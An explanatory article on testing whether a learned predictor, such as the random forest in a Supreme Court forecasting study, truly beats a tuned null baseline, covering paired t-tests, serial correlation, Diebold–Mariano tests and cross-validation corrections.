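# Testing whether a learned predictor beats a null baseline tuned on the same data

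## What does it mean for a learned predictor to beat a null baseline?

A learned predictor is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, as in spam filters and programs that forecast court decisions. Researchers usually measure it by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. A predictor that is right on 70 of 100 cases has an accuracy of 70%, but if 65 of those cases ended the same way, anyone could have scored 65% by giving that answer every time. Researchers therefore compare a learned predictor with a null baseline, a simple rule that uses little or no information about the individual case. They usually report the difference with a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

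Researchers fit a predictor on training data and measure its accuracy on separate test data, because a flexible rule can memorise its training cases and still fail on new ones. Accuracy on cases used in the fitting is in-sample accuracy, and accuracy on cases that played no part in it is out-of-sample accuracy. The distinction also applies to simple rules. The rule "guess the most common outcome of the last ten years" has a setting, the number of years. If someone chose ten because it scored best on the test cases, the rule is an in-sample tuned baseline.

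### The Supreme Court study

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) compared a learned predictor with a baseline of this kind in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (the Court study). Their data cover the US Supreme Court from 1816 to 2015, with about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes by individual justices. They predicted whether the Court would reverse the decision under review in each case, and whether each justice would vote to reverse.

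Their predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about a case, such as which court it came from and what the legal issue is, that leads to a prediction. The algorithm builds each tree from a random resample of the training data and a random selection of the available facts. Those facts came mostly from a public database of Supreme Court decisions and included the justice, the parties, the issue, the lower court and the justice's past rate of voting to reverse.

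Katz and colleagues updated the forest at the start of each Court term in October. They used only votes from earlier terms, so no votes from 1950 or later went into the 1950 predictions. They began with 125 trees and added five each term, but sometimes started afresh, for example when the Court's membership changed. They forecast Reverse for a case if a majority of the predicted votes favoured reversal.

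One of the three baselines considered in the study is always guessing Reverse, which lawyers commonly recommend. In the 35 terms before the study, 63% of case outcomes were reversals. But over most of the Court's history, reversals were the minority. They make up 11,340 of the 28,080 cases in the study's table of case results, so always guessing Reverse would have been right on only 40% of the whole record.

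Another baseline predicts the most common outcome across all past terms. It has the opposite weakness, because so many old cases ended in affirmance that it still predicts Affirm for the modern Court. Katz and colleagues estimate that it would take decades of unanimous reversals to change that prediction.

The remaining rule is a window baseline, which guesses the most common outcome of the last M terms. A shorter window adapts faster to changes in the Court but reacts more to chance runs. Katz and colleagues chose M = 10 after experiments on the whole record showed that it was nearly the best value for case accuracy. Each guess used only the ten terms before it, but the choice of ten depended on results up to 2015, even for a guess about 1850. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this use of "future information" and argued that it made their own task harder because it helped the baseline.

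The table gives the accuracies over the full period.

| What the rule predicts | Random forest | Window baseline, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases: Reverse or not | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Votes: Reverse or not | 71.9% | 66.2% |
| Votes: Affirm, Reverse or Other | 64% | 53% |

The margin on cases is 2.7 percentage points, or about 760 cases in two centuries, which is roughly four a term. Katz and colleagues report a lead of nearly 5% over the last hundred years. Their figure of 71.9% for votes seems inconsistent with their own breakdown, in which the forest was right on 48% of the 93,569 votes to reverse and 84% of the 153,206 other votes. Those rates combine to about 70%, so the true margin on votes may be nearer four points than six.

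### The record, future cases and the learning method

"The forest beat the window baseline" can simply mean that the forest was right more often on these 28,000 cases. We can check this by counting correct predictions, and a p-value is unnecessary because the claim involves no sampling.

More often people mean that a fitted predictor would also be more accurate on future cases. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a company that builds one fitted classifier into an instrument it sells for classifying blood cells, and needs to know how accurate it will be on new blood. Here the element of chance is in the test cases, since another batch of cells might have suited a rival classifier better. If a predictor's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a random batch of 100 cases typically differs from that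 by about 4.6 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), and on a batch of 10,000 by about half a point.

That calculation assumes that old and new cases come from the same source in the same proportions, which may be reasonable for blood cells. But the Supreme Court's members, docket and habits change, and the forest's lead has changed with them. Katz and colleagues found that the forest's performance dipped under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, relative to both the window baseline and the rule of always guessing Reverse.

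Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, found a similar result after retraining the model on votes since 1946 and applying it to the term that began in October 2024. The model was right on 75% of cases, compared with 73% for always guessing Reverse. The term had fewer than sixty cases, so the two-point gap is about one case. The gap vanished when Stiglitz removed facts that become available only after oral argument, such as how long the Court has taken to decide. Katz and colleagues had defended using this delay because a forecaster can update it while a case is pending. Both positions are coherent, but they concern forecasts made at different times, and a forecast made at argument cannot use the delay.

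The simple rule has also become harder to beat. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* reports that the Court reversed 47 of the 63 lower-court decisions it ruled on in the October 2024 term (74.6%), compared with an average of 71.4% since 2007. A predictor's margin over the rule across two centuries is therefore weak evidence of how it will do next term, no matter how many cases the margin is based on.

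People can also mean that the learning method is better, so that it would usually produce the more accurate predictor if trained again. Dietterich's example is an email program that keeps relearning which messages its user regards as junk. The seller has to choose a learning algorithm rather than a single filter, because the fitted filter will differ from user to user and month to month. The result then depends on chance in the training data and in the algorithm's random steps, as well as in the test cases. Dietterich also includes errors in the recorded outcomes, which limit every method. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, no method can be expected to score above 95%.

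Variation between training runs can be larger than variation between test samples. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times, changing only the random seed, and scored each version on how closely its pictures matched real ones. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new pictures from a fixed generator did. In a similar check on a language model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) held the data, settings and benchmark constant and found that the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote. Neither experiment involved random forests, whose averaging over many trees should dampen such swings, so the ratios do not carry over to the Court. Both experiments do show that an error bar computed from test cases alone can badly understate the uncertainty about a method.

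*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) describes the ideal evidence about a method as many independent training sets from the same source. The Court study has nearly 200 rounds of training, but they aren't independent, because each round's training data contain all the data of the round before, plus one term. The study also doesn't report how much its results vary across random seeds. Its results therefore show how one learning procedure performed over one stretch of history, which tells us more than a test of a single fitted rule but much less than 200 independent trials would.

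### Null hypotheses and p-values

Statistical tests account for chance by starting from a null hypothesis, the claim that the test may reject. Here it is usually that the two predictors are equally accurate. Suppose a learned predictor is more accurate in eight of ten years, with no ties. If each predictor were equally likely to come out ahead in any year, the ten years would resemble ten tosses of a fair coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of ten tosses, 56 have eight or more heads, so the p-value is 56/1,024, or about 0.055.

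*The ASA Statement on p-values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model here includes the assumption that the years are independent. If they are not, a small p-value may result from that dependence and not from any difference in accuracy.

This calculation is one-sided because it counts only results that favour the learned predictor. A two-sided test also counts eight or more wins for the baseline, and gives 0.109. A one-sided test is reasonable when the researcher fixed the direction in advance and would treat a loss the same as a tie. Choosing the direction after seeing which predictor came out ahead doubles the chance of a false alarm.

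Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The false positive rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, and the threshold is meant to cap it at 5%. In the ten-year example, only nine or ten wins give a p-value below 0.05. A fair coin produces nine or more wins with probability 11/1,024, so the false positive rate is 1.1%.

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. If the learned predictor would win 70% of years in the long run, it has only a 15% chance of winning the nine or more years out of ten needed to reject the null hypothesis. Over 100 years the threshold is 59 wins, and the same predictor would reach it about 99% of the time. So a failure to reject after ten years is very weak evidence that the two predictors are equally good.

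A p-value of 0.055 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 5.5% chance of being true. Williams reproduces the association's warning against this reading, along with its warning that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. A predictor that wins 52 of 100 comparisons has a one-sided p-value of 0.38, while one that wins 5,200 of 10,000 has the same share of wins but a p-value of about 0.00003. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that readers make fewer mistakes when they see an estimate with a range of plausible values than when they see only a significance test. For the Court, the 2.7-point difference on cases is a better guide to the forest's usefulness than any p-value.

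### Accuracy series and per-case outcomes

Researchers can compare a learned predictor with a baseline by period or by case. An accuracy series gives each predictor's accuracy in each period, which for the Court means nearly 200 pairs of annual figures. Per-case outcomes record whether each predictor was right on each case, which gives about 28,000 pairs. With either kind of data, a researcher can compute paired differences by subtracting the baseline's score from the learned predictor's on the same term or case. Williams recommends pairing because it removes variation in difficulty. A term full of hard cases lowers both accuracies, and the subtraction cancels much of the drop.

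Whether a learned predictor beats the baseline can depend on whether accuracy is averaged over terms or over cases. For example, if the learned predictor gets 15 of 20 cases right in one term and 99 of 150 in another, while the baseline gets 12 and 105, the learned predictor's accuracy is 15 points higher in the first term and 4 points lower in the second. It leads by 5.5 points on average across the two terms but gets fewer cases right overall, 114 against 117. Comparing accuracy by term gives every term the same weight, which matters because the Court decided about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990 and fewer than 90 afterwards.

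The unit also determines how much independent evidence there is. Stiglitz points out that cases in one term share influences such as public mood and relations among the justices. A forecast that misjudges the mood of a term can go wrong on many cases at once. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, describes the error of treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent, and gives a standard correction, the design effect:

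design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average number of observations in a cluster, such as a term, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. The Court averages about 140 cases a term. If ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 0.01 × 139, or about 2.4, and 28,080 cases would be equivalent to about 11,700 independent ones. If ρ were 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 3,500. These values of ρ are illustrations, and the real one could be smaller or larger.

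In a paired comparison, the relevant clustering is in the differences between the two predictors, and it can vary greatly from pair to pair. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured it for nine pairs of language models on questions grouped by subject. The median design effect was 1.88, but two pairs had values of 6.7 and 31.5 because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. The problem is worse in the Court data, where up to nine justices vote on each case and often agree, so the 240,000 votes provide far less evidence than 240,000 independent votes would.

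Katz and colleagues ran three one-sided tests. They used a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the forest's annual accuracy with that of the window baseline at M = 10. They used a binomial test to compare the forest's per-case predictions with the toss of a fair coin.

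## What does a paired t-test on an accuracy series show?

A paired t-test on two accuracy series takes the difference in accuracy for each period and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than is plausible by chance. The null hypothesis is that the true average difference is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a baseline and a learned predictor have these accuracies over ten years, in per cent.

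| Year | Baseline | Learned predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 64 | 66.2 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 70 | 74.3 | +4.3 |
| 4 | 58 | 56.8 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 66 | 68.9 | +2.9 |
| 6 | 72 | 77.0 | +5.0 |
| 7 | 62 | 63.8 | +1.8 |
| 8 | 68 | 65.9 | −2.1 |
| 9 | 74 | 78.0 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 56 | 57.0 | +1.0 |

The differences add up to 21.0, so their mean is 2.1 points. To judge whether that is large, we need to know how much the difference varies from year to year. Subtracting 2.1 from each difference, squaring the results and adding them gives 48.34. Dividing by 9 gives the variance, 5.37. Its square root, 2.32 points, is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical year lies from the mean. We divide by 9 because the ten deviations must add up to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth, and the estimate is said to have nine degrees of freedom.

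The mean of ten years varies less than a single year does. Its typical error, the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of periods:

standard error = 2.32 / √10 = 0.73

t = mean / standard error = 2.1 / 0.73 = 2.87

We estimate the standard deviation from only ten numbers, so we use the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom. Its wider tails raise the two-sided 5% threshold to 2.26, from the 1.96 we would use if we knew the true standard deviation. A t of 2.87 has a two-sided p-value of 0.019, or 0.009 one-sided. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean lead is 2.1 ± 2.26 × 0.73, or about 0.4 to 3.8 points.

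The learned predictor won eight of these ten years. In the coin-toss example, the same record gave a two-sided p-value of 0.109 when we counted only wins. The t-test gives a smaller p-value because it also uses the sizes of the differences, and the two losses here are small.

Pairing matters even more because the baseline's accuracy ranges from 56% to 74%, and the learned predictor's accuracy rises and falls with it. If we treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 3.05 points instead of 0.73, t would be 0.69, and the p-value would be about 0.5.

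The t-statistic is also √n times the ratio of the mean difference to the standard deviation of the differences, where n is the number of periods. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out that this ratio is the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare a fund's returns with their volatility. The paper is about economic forecasts, but the arithmetic is the same for accuracies. In the example the ratio is 0.91. Over 40 years the same ratio would give a t of 5.7, although the lead would still be 2.1 points.

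### The mean over periods and the pooled accuracy

The test compares mean accuracy over periods, and the earlier two-term example showed that a predictor can lead on that mean while getting fewer cases right overall. The opposite can happen too. Suppose a learned predictor scores 61% against the baseline's 58% on 200 cases in one period, and 50% against 70% on 20 cases in the next. It has the higher pooled accuracy, the share of all cases right, with 132 correct predictions to 130, but its mean accuracy over the two periods is 8.5 points lower.

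Both figures are correct. Someone who has to act on every case cares about the pooled figure, while someone who wants to know how a typical year goes may prefer the period mean. Weighting each period by its number of cases makes the period mean equal to the pooled lead, (200 × 3 − 20 × 20) / 220 ≈ 0.9 points. The Court study's accuracies of 70.2% and 67.5% are pooled over all cases, but its t-test is on the mean over terms, so the p-value does not strictly apply to the 2.7-point gap.

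### Outliers and small periods

The t-test requires the mean of the differences to be roughly normally distributed, not the accuracies themselves. This is usually a safe assumption with 200 periods, but with ten, a single extreme value can change the result. If the learned predictor's lead in year 6 had been 25 points instead of 5, the mean lead would rise from 2.1 to 4.1 points, but the p-value would also rise, from 0.019 to 0.12, because the outlier increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean. Rank tests, covered below, limit the influence of such values.

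Extreme differences often come from periods with few cases. If two predictors are equally accurate in the long run and exactly one of them is right on 30% of cases, their accuracy difference over n cases has a standard deviation of about √(0.3/n). This is 3.9 points for 200 cases and 12 points for 20. The 20-point deficit in the small period above amounts to four cases and is well within the range of chance.

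Unequal noise across periods does not bias the standard error, because the spread of the differences already includes it. But it makes the test less powerful, because an equal-weighted mean gives the noisiest periods as much influence as the most reliable ones. The test also needs at least two periods. Stiglitz's rerun of the forest on the October 2024 term gives only one difference from the rule of always guessing Reverse, so the variability of the differences cannot be estimated.

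### Serial correlation

Independence between periods is the assumption that most often fails. If good years for the learned predictor tend to follow other good years, ten years of results contain less information than ten independent results would. There are good reasons to expect this at the Supreme Court, where justices serve for decades. The window baseline makes the same prediction for as long as one outcome remains the most common over the last ten terms, so it can be wrong about the Court's direction for years. The forest also keeps most of its trees from one term to the next, and Katz and colleagues note that this makes it likely to give similar predictions for similar cases in adjacent terms.

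Let r be the correlation between the differences in neighbouring periods. In the simplest model, the correlation between periods two apart is r², three apart r³, and so on. The variance of the mean is then larger than the t-test assumes by a factor of 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which for a long series comes to:

variance inflation = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

If r is 0.3, the factor is 1.3/0.7, or 1.86. The true standard error is √1.86, or 1.36, times the one in the formula, so t should be divided by 1.36. Without this correction, a nominal 5% test on a long series would reject a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time. At r = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the false positive rate is about 26%.

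Zwiers and von Storch (1993), writing for climate scientists in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, express the same correction as an equivalent sample size, n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, 200 terms would be worth about 67 independent ones. The correction depends on r, which has to be estimated from the data. To measure the effect of this, they simulated series with a true mean of zero, lengths from 15 to 240 and r from 0.3 to 0.9, and ran the corrected test a thousand times in each setting. It still rejected too often when the series were short or strongly correlated, and worked as designed only when the equivalent sample size was above about 30.

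The ten-year example is far below that level. Its estimated r is −0.35, but an estimate from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3 and tends to come out too low, so the true value could easily be zero or somewhat positive. Zwiers and von Storch recommend never setting the equivalent sample size above the actual one, which would leave t at 2.87. If the true r were 0.3, t would fall to about 2.1, below the threshold of 2.26. The apparently clear result therefore depends on an assumption that ten years of data can't check. (Folds in cross-validation are dependent for a different reason, which the next section covers.)

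### The t-tests on Supreme Court data

For case outcomes, Katz and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of order 10⁻⁵ for the forest against the window baseline with M = 10. For justices' votes, the p-value is of order 10⁻¹¹ when the forest only separates Reverse from everything else, and 10⁻⁵⁸ when it chooses among Affirm, Reverse and Other.

The p-value is tiny mainly because the window baseline almost never predicts Other, the category for recusals and unusual dispositions. The baseline got 1% of the 39,540 Other votes right, and the forest got 59%. That gap alone accounts for about 9 of the 11 points by which the forest leads on the three-way task. The p-value has little to do with whether the forest is better at telling Affirm from Reverse.

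For cases, a one-sided p-value of order 10⁻⁵ over about 200 terms implies a t of roughly 4. Autocorrelation would have to inflate the variance by a factor of (4/2)² = 4 to bring t down to 2. The inflation factor is (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the lag-one autocorrelation, so this would require r = 0.6.

Katz and his colleagues reported an exact t for an earlier version of the forest in a 2015 notebook of code and results, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, which covers the 64 terms from 1951 to 2014. The notebook used a different baseline, which predicted the most common outcome in all earlier terms of its data. Because those data began in 1946, the baseline always predicted Reverse. For case accuracy, the notebook reports t = 5.82, with a two-sided p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. This t would fall to 4.3 with r = 0.3 and to 3.4 with r = 0.5. Bringing it below 2 would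 take an inflation of (5.82/2)² = 8.5, or an r of about 0.79.

Such a high correlation between neighbouring terms is implausible, because part of the variation in the differences comes from chance in which cases came up. Exactly one of the two predictors was right on about 14% of the notebook's records, and there were about 125 cases a term, so chance alone would give each term's difference a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The forest led by 3.2 points overall. If its average lead per term was similar, a t of 5.82 over 64 terms implies a total standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so chance accounts for more than half of the variance. This chance variation is independent from term to term, so r can't be much above 0.45.

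This doesn't fully establish the result, because the formula assumes that the correlation falls quickly as the gap between terms grows. A slow drift in the forest's advantage, masked by yearly noise, could produce a modest correlation between neighbouring terms that persists for decades. If the remaining 45% of the variance came from a drift with a correlation of 0.9 from one term to the next, the correct t would be about 2. We would need the correlations at longer gaps to rule this out, and the notebook doesn't report them.

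### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have a standard tool for this problem. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed it in 1995 for comparing two series of forecasts. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, describes it as simply a test that the mean of the observed differences is zero, with a standard error that allows for serial correlation:

DM = mean difference / √(long-run variance / n)

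long-run variance = c₀ + 2 × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, c₁ is the covariance between differences one period apart, c₂ between differences two periods apart, and so on. The weights w shrink to zero as the gap grows, because a short series can't give reliable estimates of covariances across long gaps. The gap at which the weights reach zero is the bandwidth.

In the ten-year example, c₀ is 4.83 (dividing by 10 rather than 9) and c₁ is −1.69. With a weight of one half on c₁ and zero on the rest, the long-run variance is 4.83 − 1.69 = 3.14, and DM is 2.1/√0.314 = 3.75. This is larger than the plain t of 2.87 because the estimated covariance is negative, but ten observations are too few to trust the stronger result.

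A Diebold–Mariano test also doesn't necessarily include the correction. Diebold and Mariano originally recommended including covariances only at lags up to one less than the number of periods being forecast ahead, since the errors of an ideal forecast are uncorrelated beyond that. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for these tests, note that for forecasts one period ahead this leaves only the ordinary variance. With the usual small-sample adjustment, the statistic is then exactly the paired t, so a Diebold–Mariano test on annual accuracies with these settings is a paired t-test.

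*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) used the one-day-ahead version to compare neural networks with the simplest forecast of the S&P 500 share index, that tomorrow's value will equal today's. Over 966 trading days the statistics were +1.35 and +1.15, where a positive sign means that the network had the larger errors. Neither is significant, which the paper rightly treats as a sign of low power and not as evidence that the networks match the simple forecast.

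Shin and Schor give an example in which the choice of correction decides the result. They compared professional forecasters' estimates of US economic growth in the current quarter with a no-change forecast, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The ordinary variance gave a statistic of 2.79. A conventional correction reduced it to 2.24, which still passed the usual threshold of 1.96. A version with a bandwidth of nine quarters gave 2.26 but didn't reject the null hypothesis, because it uses a higher threshold, about 2.64 here, to allow for uncertainty in the estimated long-run variance. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the stricter methods when the two kinds disagree in a short series, because the conventional ones rejected true null hypotheses too often in their simulations.

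### Blocks of periods

To avoid estimating the covariances, we can divide the series into blocks of consecutive periods, average the differences within each block, and run an ordinary t-test on the block averages. If the blocks are long enough, their averages are nearly independent. Pairing up the years in the example gives five averages of 2.65, 1.55, 3.95, −0.15 and 2.50. Their mean is still 2.1, the t is 3.09, and with four degrees of freedom the two-sided p-value is 0.037. With only five blocks, the test has little power. In Shin and Schor's example, five blocks of eight quarters gave a t of 2.15, below the threshold of 2.78.

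The block bootstrap also uses runs of consecutive periods, but it replaces the t-distribution with resampling. The steps are:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every difference, so that the null hypothesis is true of the adjusted data.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they make a series of the original length, and compute its mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the resampled mean is at least as large as the one observed.

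The method preserves correlation between neighbouring periods because the periods within a block stay together, but it needs plenty of blocks. The five pairs above allow only 3,125 possible resamples, and the largest possible mean is 1.85, from drawing the best pair five times. None reaches 2.1, so the one-sided p-value is zero. This absurd result occurs because the bootstrap treats the five observed blocks as if they were every kind of block that could occur. Two hundred Court terms in blocks of ten would give 20 blocks, which is better but still not many. Longer blocks would capture slower drift, but there would be fewer of them.

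### When the lead changes over time

All these corrections assume that the differences have one stable average. Diebold requires the mean of the differences, and the covariances between them, to stay the same throughout the series. He recommends plotting the differences and testing them for trends and breaks.

In the Court data, the forest's advantage over the baseline does not look stable over time. Katz and colleagues kept a running tally against the M = 10 baseline, adding a point for each term the forest won and subtracting one for each term it lost. The forest did poorly in the early decades but began to win consistently after the Civil War, especially from the start of the Fuller Court in 1888. Its lead then shrank under Chief Justice Roberts. Katz and colleagues suggest that the baseline had an early advantage because its window was tuned on the whole record, while the forest had only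 25 years of data to train on at the start.

Suppose a predictor trailed by 2 points for 60 terms and then led by 5 points for 140. Its mean lead would be 2.9 points, which matches neither period, and someone forecasting the next term would want the recent 5-point lead. The average can also hide a difference completely. If the predictor led by 3 points for 100 terms and then trailed by 3 for 100, the mean would be zero and a paired t-test would find no difference, although the two predictors were never equally good.

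Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes how economists used interest rates to forecast the dollar-pound exchange rate and compared these forecasts with a random walk, which in effect predicts no change. Tests of average performance found no significant difference, and Rossi attributes this to each forecast being better at different times.

*Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) proposes two tests for cases where the relative accuracy of two forecasts may change over time. The fluctuation test computes the standardised average difference over a moving window and compares its largest value with a critical value. The one-time reversal test splits the series at each possible date and finds the split where the average differences in the two parts are jointly furthest from zero. Both tests need higher thresholds than an ordinary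 t-test because the largest of many statistics often looks significant by chance.

The same problem arises if we pick out the Roberts Court after seeing the chart. An ordinary t-test on those terms would have a false positive rate above 5%, because we would have chosen them for their dip. It would also have little power, because the study includes only ten terms under Roberts. If the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as the 2015 notebook suggests, the mean over ten terms has a standard error of 1.4 points. The lead would have to change by more than 3 points before the test could reliably distinguish the change from chance.

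## What changes when the accuracy series comes from cross-validation?

Many datasets have no time order, so researchers produce an accuracy series by cross-validation instead. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the cases at random into K equal groups, called folds. They train the predictor on all the folds but one, measure its accuracy on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. With ten folds and 1,000 cases, each round trains on 900 cases and tests on 100. Scoring a baseline on the same folds gives ten paired differences in accuracy, and many researchers then run a paired t-test on them.

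Cross-validation suits small datasets because every case is used for both training and testing. But the ten differences are not independent. Any two training sets share 800 of their 900 cases, so an odd batch of training cases affects most of the ten fitted predictors in the same way. Each test fold is also part of the training sets in the other nine rounds, so unusual cases in one fold affect both the score when that fold is tested and the predictors fitted in the other rounds.

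### Why the spread between folds is too small

Let σ² be the variance of one fold's difference over fresh datasets, and ρ the correlation between the differences of two folds. Correlated differences lie closer together than independent ones, so their sample variance is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). But their mean varies more than a mean of independent values:

variance of the mean = σ² × (1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K)

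With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, the variance of the mean is 0.19σ². The t-test estimates this variance by dividing the sample variance by ten, which gives 0.09σ² on average. The t-statistic is therefore too large by a factor of √(0.19/0.09) ≈ 1.45, and a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time.

We could correct for this if we knew ρ, but we can't estimate it from one run of cross-validation. The ten differences give a sample mean and a sample variance, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, σ² and ρ. Suppose the mean lead is 2 points and the sample variance is 4. Each row of this table fits those data equally well.

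| Assumed ρ | Implied σ² | Standard error of the mean | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.18 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.10 | 0.95 |

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no formula based on the errors on individual cases gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every distribution of the data. Any usable test therefore has to assume something about the correlation or split the data differently.

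### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, objected that most significance tests in machine learning ignored the variation that comes from the choice of training set. The best-known correction from their work assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in each test set, which is 0.1 for ten folds. The variance of the mean is then the sample variance times 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), where J is the number of differences, and ρ/(1 − ρ) is simply the ratio of test cases to training cases:

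t = mean / √((1/J + test cases / training cases) × sample variance)

Suppose a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation five times, with new random folds each time. This gives 50 paired differences, each from a split with a test-to-training ratio of 1/9. Let the mean difference be 0.025 (2.5 percentage points) and the standard deviation 0.040.

- The plain paired t-test has a standard error of 0.040 × √(1/50) = 0.0057, so t is 4.42 and the two-sided p-value is 0.00006.
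- The corrected test has a standard error of 0.040 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 0.0145, so t is 1.73 and the p-value is 0.09.

More repetitions would help only a little. As J grows, the 1/50 term shrinks towards zero but the 1/9 term stays, so with the same mean and standard deviation, t could never exceed 1.88.

The result depends on the assumed correlation ρ. If ρ were 0.05, the same 50 differences would give a t of 2.32 and a p-value of about 0.025. If it were 0.2, t would be 1.20 and the p-value 0.24. Nadeau and Bengio's choice is a reasonable default, but it can't be confirmed from the data.

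### How common the error is

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports how often researchers ignore this dependence. The researchers searched biomedical journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare predictors. Of the 1,875 papers they found, 1,008 did not clearly report a test or a confidence interval. Only 210 described a test on fold results clearly enough to judge, and 204 of those (97%) used one that assumes independent folds. This percentage was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in papers that shared their data and code.

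To measure the consequences, the researchers built pairs of predictors that were equally good by construction. They drew a sample from a large dataset, made two copies, and shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in each copy, choosing the cases independently. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies and tested both predictors on the original labels. Since the two copies had the same amount of noise, every significant difference was a false positive. The experiment covered 420 scenarios, using images of handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways, with samples of 100 to 2,000 cases, ten noise levels and three ways of tuning the algorithm.

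The paired t-test had an average false positive rate of about 19% with one run of ten-fold cross-validation. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the cross-validation 30 times and entered all 300 differences into the test, the rate was 77%, and it rose towards 100% with more repetitions. With a constant ρ of 0.1, the formula above predicts similar rates of 15% for ten differences and 74% for 300.

A finding can still be true if its test was invalid. A large difference can remain significant after the correction, and the average accuracy over the folds is still a sound estimate. The 97% figure means that those papers' p-values did not have the stated error rate. It applies only to the 210 papers that described their tests well, and the other papers could be better or worse.

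### Repeated runs counted as independent data

False positives increase with repetition because the plain test treats each new division into folds as new data. Two equally good predictors will almost always differ slightly on any particular sample of 1,000 cases, and repeatedly dividing those cases measures that difference more precisely. The plain test on repeated random splits correctly tests whether one predictor scores better over all possible divisions of these 1,000 cases. But researchers usually want to know about new cases from the same source, and repeating the splits doesn't add any new cases.

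The researcher chooses the number of folds and repetitions, and that choice can also decide the result. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues tested this on three sets of brain scans in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*. In each round they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights each measurement. They then made two versions of it, adding a random vector to the weights in one and subtracting the same vector in the other, so that neither had a built-in advantage. They compared the two with a paired t-test and repeated the procedure 100 times for each combination of folds and repetitions.

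In the task of telling boys from girls, increasing the number of runs from one to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. Increasing the number of folds from two to 50 raised it by 7 points. The corrected t-test gave larger p-values, but they still tended to be smaller with 50 folds than with two. A researcher could therefore try several combinations of runs and folds and report whichever gave a significant result.

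The shares of significant results in this experiment are not pure false positive rates, because Jafrasteh and colleagues kept the same random vector through all the rounds of a comparison. One version may really have been slightly better for that vector, and a more sensitive test should sometimes detect this. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the p-value depends on the researcher's choice of folds and repetitions than it is evidence of how often the test is wrong.

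The same error occurs with random splits that are not folds. In *Missing links prediction*, Santucci, Cimini and Squartini (2026) compared models from statistical physics with gradient-boosted decision trees at finding hidden links in the network of countries that trade with one another. For each of the 11 years from 1990 to 2000, they made 40 random splits, each hiding 10% of the links, and scored both methods on every split. They ran a plain paired t-test on all 440 score differences.

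The 40 splits of one year reuse a single network, so this is the same mistake as counting repeated folds as independent. If the years were independent, the correction would divide t by √(1 + 40/9), or 2.3. If differences from separate years were as correlated as those within a year, it would divide t by √(1 + 440/9), or 7.1. A reported t would therefore have to exceed a threshold between 4.6 and 14 to remain significant, depending on how correlated the years are. The years are far from independent, since the network had the same number of countries from 1993 onwards and between 9,864 and 9,866 links in each of the last three years.

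Even the larger divisor may be too small, because the test sets overlap. Each one contains the hidden links and every pair of countries that did not trade. In 2000 there were 5,711 such pairs and about 990 hidden links, so about 85% of the test cases were the same in all 40 splits. Santucci and colleagues report that testing each year separately does not change the results, but each of those tests still treats 40 splits of one network as independent. Their findings that one method is significantly better need a new test. The correction only makes t smaller, so it does not affect their findings of no significant difference.

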